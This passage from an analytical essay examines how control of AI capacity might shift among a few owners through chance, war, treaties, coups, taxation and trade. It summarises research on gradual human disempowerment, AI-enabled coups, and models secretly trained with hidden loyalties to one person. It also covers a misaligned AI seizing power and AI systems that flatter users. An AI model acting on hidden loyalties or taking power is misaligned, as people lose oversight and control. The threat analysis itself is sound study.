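When no unclaimed resources are left, an owner can gain share only if another loses it. Saving would then lose much of its advantage, because an owner that collects a fifth of the Sun's light and uses all of it on concerts would still collect a fifth the next year. Owners would still benefit from conserving stocks that run down, such as hydrogen, and from maintaining their equipment.

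Small differences in attrition could matter more after growth ends than during it, because random gains and losses might get smaller too. Suppose one owner loses 0.1 percentage points a year less than another to accidents and decay. With a volatility of 30%, this advantage would take 180,000 years to match the typical effect of luck. If a mature economy had a volatility of 1%, it would take 200 years. The Sun has about five billion years left, so even very slow selection could finish unless something blocked it.

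War could change shares much faster. If the chance of one owner conquering another were one in 10,000 each year, a conquest would almost certainly happen within 100,000 years. But with five owners and no newcomers, there can be only four conquests before one owner is left. If pairs fought at random and one owner had a 60% chance of winning any war, it would be the last survivor about 30% of the time, compared with 20% if all were equally strong.

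Owners who understood these odds might prefer a treaty that fixed their shares, because even the strongest of them would probably lose the gamble. The hard part would be trusting each other to keep the treaty for millions of years, though AI systems that every side could inspect might help.

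## Whether the first allocation of AI control decides the outcome

A treaty between owners would preserve the shares they held when they signed it. Without one, their shares would keep changing, but the first allocation could still matter more than anything the owners did afterwards.

The argument starts from the finding that luck can outweigh most differences in strategy for decades when principals are few. If no principal has an advantage, each one's expected share at every later date equals its share today, as in the neutral Moran process. Changing the initial shares therefore changes the expected final shares by the same amount. For example, a government that moved 10 percentage points of AI capacity from one principal to another in the first year would also shift each one's expected final share by 10 points.

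Moran's formula lets us compare a better start with a better strategy. The table gives the chance that a strategy takes over a group of ten principals.

| Advantage per generation | Starts with 1 of 10 | Starts with 2 of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 12% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% |

A 5% advantage adds only about two percentage points to the chance of a strategy that starts with one principal. Starting with a second principal doubles the chance, from 12% to 24%. A strategy with one principal would need an advantage of about 20% to gain as much as a strategy with no advantage gains from a second principal.

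Under pure drift, moving 10 percentage points of capacity from one owner to another has the same effect on the expected outcome in year 50 as in year one, if the outcome is still undecided. Acting early matters mainly because moving the same share takes less capacity. If total capacity doubles every year, a tenth of it in year ten is about a thousand times as much as a tenth today. Large owners can also resist losing their share, and the allocation may become locked in before anyone acts.

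*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) makes a similar argument that doesn't rely on drift. It supposes that AI systems with their own goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as those AI systems, then by symmetry the AI systems and each group have the same expected share, so people keep 99% in expectation. Christiano credits this reasoning to Jessica Taylor. It also applies to principals if each can copy any strategy that works for another.

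*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives selection a larger role. It predicts that once machines can replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to those among them who save the most and invest for long-run growth. A family that spent its fortune could hardly ever recover, because nobody could earn a new one by working. On this view, the first allocation determines who can compete, but the outcome also depends on how patient those owners are.

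### What could weaken the link

Redistribution would gradually erase the initial differences. If a government took 2% of every holding each year and divided the proceeds equally, those differences would halve about every 34 years.

Owners may also change their goals. If each succession has a 30% chance of bringing substantially new goals, as assumed earlier, a founder's goals would have only a 17% chance of surviving five successions. Even if the founder's company still had its original share, the first allocation would be a poor predictor of the company's later goals.

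Some owners will use much of their capacity for purposes other than gaining influence. In Christiano's example, if people devoted only a tenth of their resources to influencing the future while the AI systems devoted everything, the AI systems would have about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objects that even a one-time loss could destroy much of the future's potential value. He adds that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, and that an AI system that respects those mistakes will compete less well. An obedient AI system could therefore put an owner who insists on a bad plan at a disadvantage.

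### One winner or several

An expected share of 10% can mean that an owner keeps a tenth of all capacity forever, or that it has one chance in ten of getting everything. An owner that wants as many happy lives as possible might not care which. An owner that wants to preserve one language needs very little capacity, so it would much prefer the guaranteed tenth.

The number of principals matters for a similar reason. If one person in ten holds some moral view and the principals are a random sample of people, the view's expected share is 10% however many principals there are. But the chance that at least one principal holds it rises from 10% with one principal to 41% with five and 65% with ten. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) counts concentrated power as an obstacle to a very good future partly because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views.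 Real AI owners are far from a random sample, so a view that is common among the public could be missing from all of them.

The rules between owners affect which of these outcomes occurs. If a leader is allowed to buy or conquer its last rivals, chance will probably produce a single winner. If owners can enforce each other's claims, several could survive indefinitely with the same expected shares. The people who write these rules might therefore influence the outcome as much as the people who decide the first allocation.

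### Do owners stay in control?

All of this assumes that principals really direct their AI capacity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system trying to seize power.

They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well because they needed people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, and they also need soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. AI could make people unnecessary in all these roles at about the same time. Firms and states that kept humans in charge would then lose to those that didn't, and the winners could use their wealth to change laws and public opinion in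 their favour.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder result, in which people get richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy, and a harsher one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent either result.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence, but expects it to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. If machines did all the work and owned nothing, all income would go to the people who owned the machines. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might keep those wages near subsistence, and governments could tax them heavily. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses control despite well-aligned AI is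 about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson also asks how such a small group could lose everything by competing. A few dozen people would control the leading countries and companies, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and help them reach agreements. To make the best case for the opposing view, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt models for customers. In this scenario, many people come to prefer AI that flatters them and adopt ideologies that allow AI systems to pursue their own goals. People who object use AI less, so they lose ground. If Davidson is right, having few principals makes this kind of collective failure easier to avoid, although it increases the role of luck in who wins.

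Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that institutions steer the people who nominally own or run them. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, for example, but he has no say in how high they are or how the government spends them. Similarly, an AI system in a finance ministry might serve the ministry's rules and interests while the minister merely approves its decisions. The history of the monarchy only partly supports this, because kings also lost power through open conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

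The dispute remains even if AI systems are obedient, because a system has to obey someone in particular. Davidson's view seems stronger for a company whose founder holds most of the votes, since he could tell its systems to follow him personally and would probably notice if they stopped. The institutional reply seems stronger for a government department or a company with no dominant shareholder, where nobody has clear authority to change the instructions.

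In a comment on Trammell's essay, a contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the human share of capital will probably fall to about zero, because rapid change will create new kinds of capital that AI systems will understand before people do. But an owner with an obedient AI system could invest using that system's knowledge. People would lose nearly everything only if AI systems owned property themselves or served their owners badly, and Davidson sees no competitive pressure on people to let AI systems own property.

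*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If social disruption slowed that progress, people might have more time to change who controls AI.

### Preventing coups

The largest sudden change in the allocation could come from a coup. Until now, people who wanted to seize a country have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need. A head of state might replace human staff with systems loyal only to him, or a developer might secretly train its models to serve one person. A few people might also keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

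Davidson and his co-authors want developers to make AI systems refuse to help with coups, and want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties. They also propose giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems. These measures have to be in place before the systems are powerful enough for a coup, so they are probably the most urgent way to influence the outcome.

A coup also favours owners who are willing to attempt one. Suppose one of ten equal owners attempts a coup that has a 30% chance of winning everything, and loses its whole share if the coup fails. Its expected share rises from 10% to 30%, while the expected share of each of the other nine falls to 7.8%. Preventing coups therefore removes an advantage for ruthless owners as well as a source of luck.

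One objection is that if a system refuses some of its owner's orders, somebody has to decide which ones it should refuse. Governments and AI companies would probably write those rules, and they are also the most likely to attempt a coup. Safeguards against coups also don't stop an owner from gaining control legally over 30 years.

A comment on *AI-enabled coups* gives another reason to prevent such coups. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power and would have few people to monitor it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself, so a leader who expected to become the only principal might end up with no control.

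### Spreading ownership early

Governments could instead spread ownership of AI before it becomes very valuable. Shares are a poor guide to how equally AI would be owned without such a policy. According to Trammell, the richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the country's publicly traded stock, and the poorer half hold 1%. Most people cannot invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Trammell suggests making it easier for companies to sell shares to the public, or letting banks invest small savers' deposits more freely.

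Wider shareholding spreads income more reliably than control. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has a majority of the votes at Meta, although other investors own most of the shares. Trammell cites an extreme case, Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal to merge the leading AI efforts into a few large public companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities. Millions of people might own such a company, but one board could decide the goals of most of the world's AI systems.

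Distributing computing power would come closer to distributing control, since whoever runs the chips can choose what they do. But a poor country that received chips might rent them to a leading lab, as SpaceX did with a whole data centre. People who received equal holdings would also use them differently. If a tenth of them spent 1% of their holdings each year and the rest spent 5%, the slower spenders would have about 87% of the total after a century. Trammell considers limits on how fast people can spend their capital, to keep anyone from permanently losing the assets their family lives on.

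Antitrust law can block mergers or break up dominant firms, but it is slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge decided on remedies in September 2025, without breaking up the company. If AI capacity doubles every seven to nine months, it would double about seven or eight times during a case that long. A breakup may also leave the same people in charge. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the division of Standard Oil into 34 companies, and John D. Rockefeller kept his proportional stake in each.

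Antitrust law could block a peaceful settlement. A treaty in which rival AI companies promised never to take each other's share would slow drift and reduce the risk of a single winner, but competition authorities usually treat such promises as an illegal cartel.

### Taxing capital later

A government that did not change the first allocation could still tax large holdings afterwards. Trammell argues that steeply progressive taxes on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality within limits once AI can replace labour. He would tax large inheritances in particular, because people tend to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they spend themselves. He also suggests a minimum rate of spending, which would stop the most patient owners' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's.

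Capital can move to avoid these taxes, and fast growth makes this easier. In Trammell's example, an investor has equal amounts in two countries. When one raises its tax, the investor puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes a year at most. A country that attracted enough capital might become too powerful for others to punish. Land and minerals cannot move, but they provide only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them would not raise enough to limit inequality for long.

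The economist Brian Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that even if every country agreed on the same tax, owners could avoid it by saving less. People would then have less capital to work with, so wages would fall. Albrecht thinks the conditions that let capital grow explosively also make workers bear more of the tax. He doubts that labour's share of income will fall to zero. Chips might lose 30% of their value each year as better ones appear, so investors who want a 3% return would need new capital to earn about 33% a year, however much capital already existed.

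Albrecht's objection is serious for workers' incomes but has less force on who controls AI. An owner that saves less because of the tax loses share, which is the purpose of a tax on the largest holdings. The greater danger is that an owner escapes the tax while its rivals pay it. Competition would then favour whoever was best at avoiding taxes or persuading governments to grant exemptions.

Taxes may also come too late. If capacity doubled every year and owners permanently divided up the available resources after 13 doublings, the 2% tax would have removed only about 23% of the initial differences by then. The state must also remain able to collect the tax. Trammell thinks that ordinary people could keep some political power after they stop being needed as workers, because many of them could still do great damage. The contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* replies in the comments that threats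 such as engineered viruses endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. Governments might also respond by restricting the population instead of sharing power with it.

If governments managed to limit inequality permanently, Trammell expects that families with the most children would gain a larger share of total income, because each child would get roughly the same income however many siblings they had. Redistribution would then select for large families instead of patience.

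### Trade between owners

Owners might also get much more of what they want by bargaining. Forethought imagines one group that wants a pleasant, fairly conventional human future and another that wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The first could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy they can reach. Each would get nearly everything it cares about, even if one had started with far less power.

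An owner's initial share need not determine its final share if owners can trade present resources for later ones. A patient owner with 10% of today's AI capacity might help an impatient owner carry out its plans for this century in exchange for the impatient owner's claims on later resources. The patient owner could then control most resources in the distant future without having grown faster or been luckier. AI might make these bargains easier to find and enforce, even between owners who do not trust each other.

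Trade helps much less when both sides want as much as possible of the same resource. Two owners who want to fill the universe with temples to different gods have little to offer each other, although their goals look similar. Each might gain more by trading with an owner who wants to protect wild planets. Extremely rich owners may also come to want ever more resources, so the gains from trade could be smaller than Forethought's example suggests.

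Threats are a more serious problem. An owner that cares about animals could lose resources to a rival that threatens to mistreat them, even if the rival never carries out the threat. If some owners did carry out their threats, then on moral views that give more weight to suffering than to happiness, the harm could outweigh the benefits of trade. Forethought is unsure whether owners could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

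The terms of a bargain also depend on how much power each side has and on what would happen without an agreement. An owner that could easily win a war can demand more than one that would lose it, so the first allocation still matters when everyone negotiates. A bargain would be harder to reach later. Most people today would be satisfied with health, comfort and security, which a rich world could provide with a small share of its resources. Once they had those, they would want extra resources for whatever they could never have enough of.
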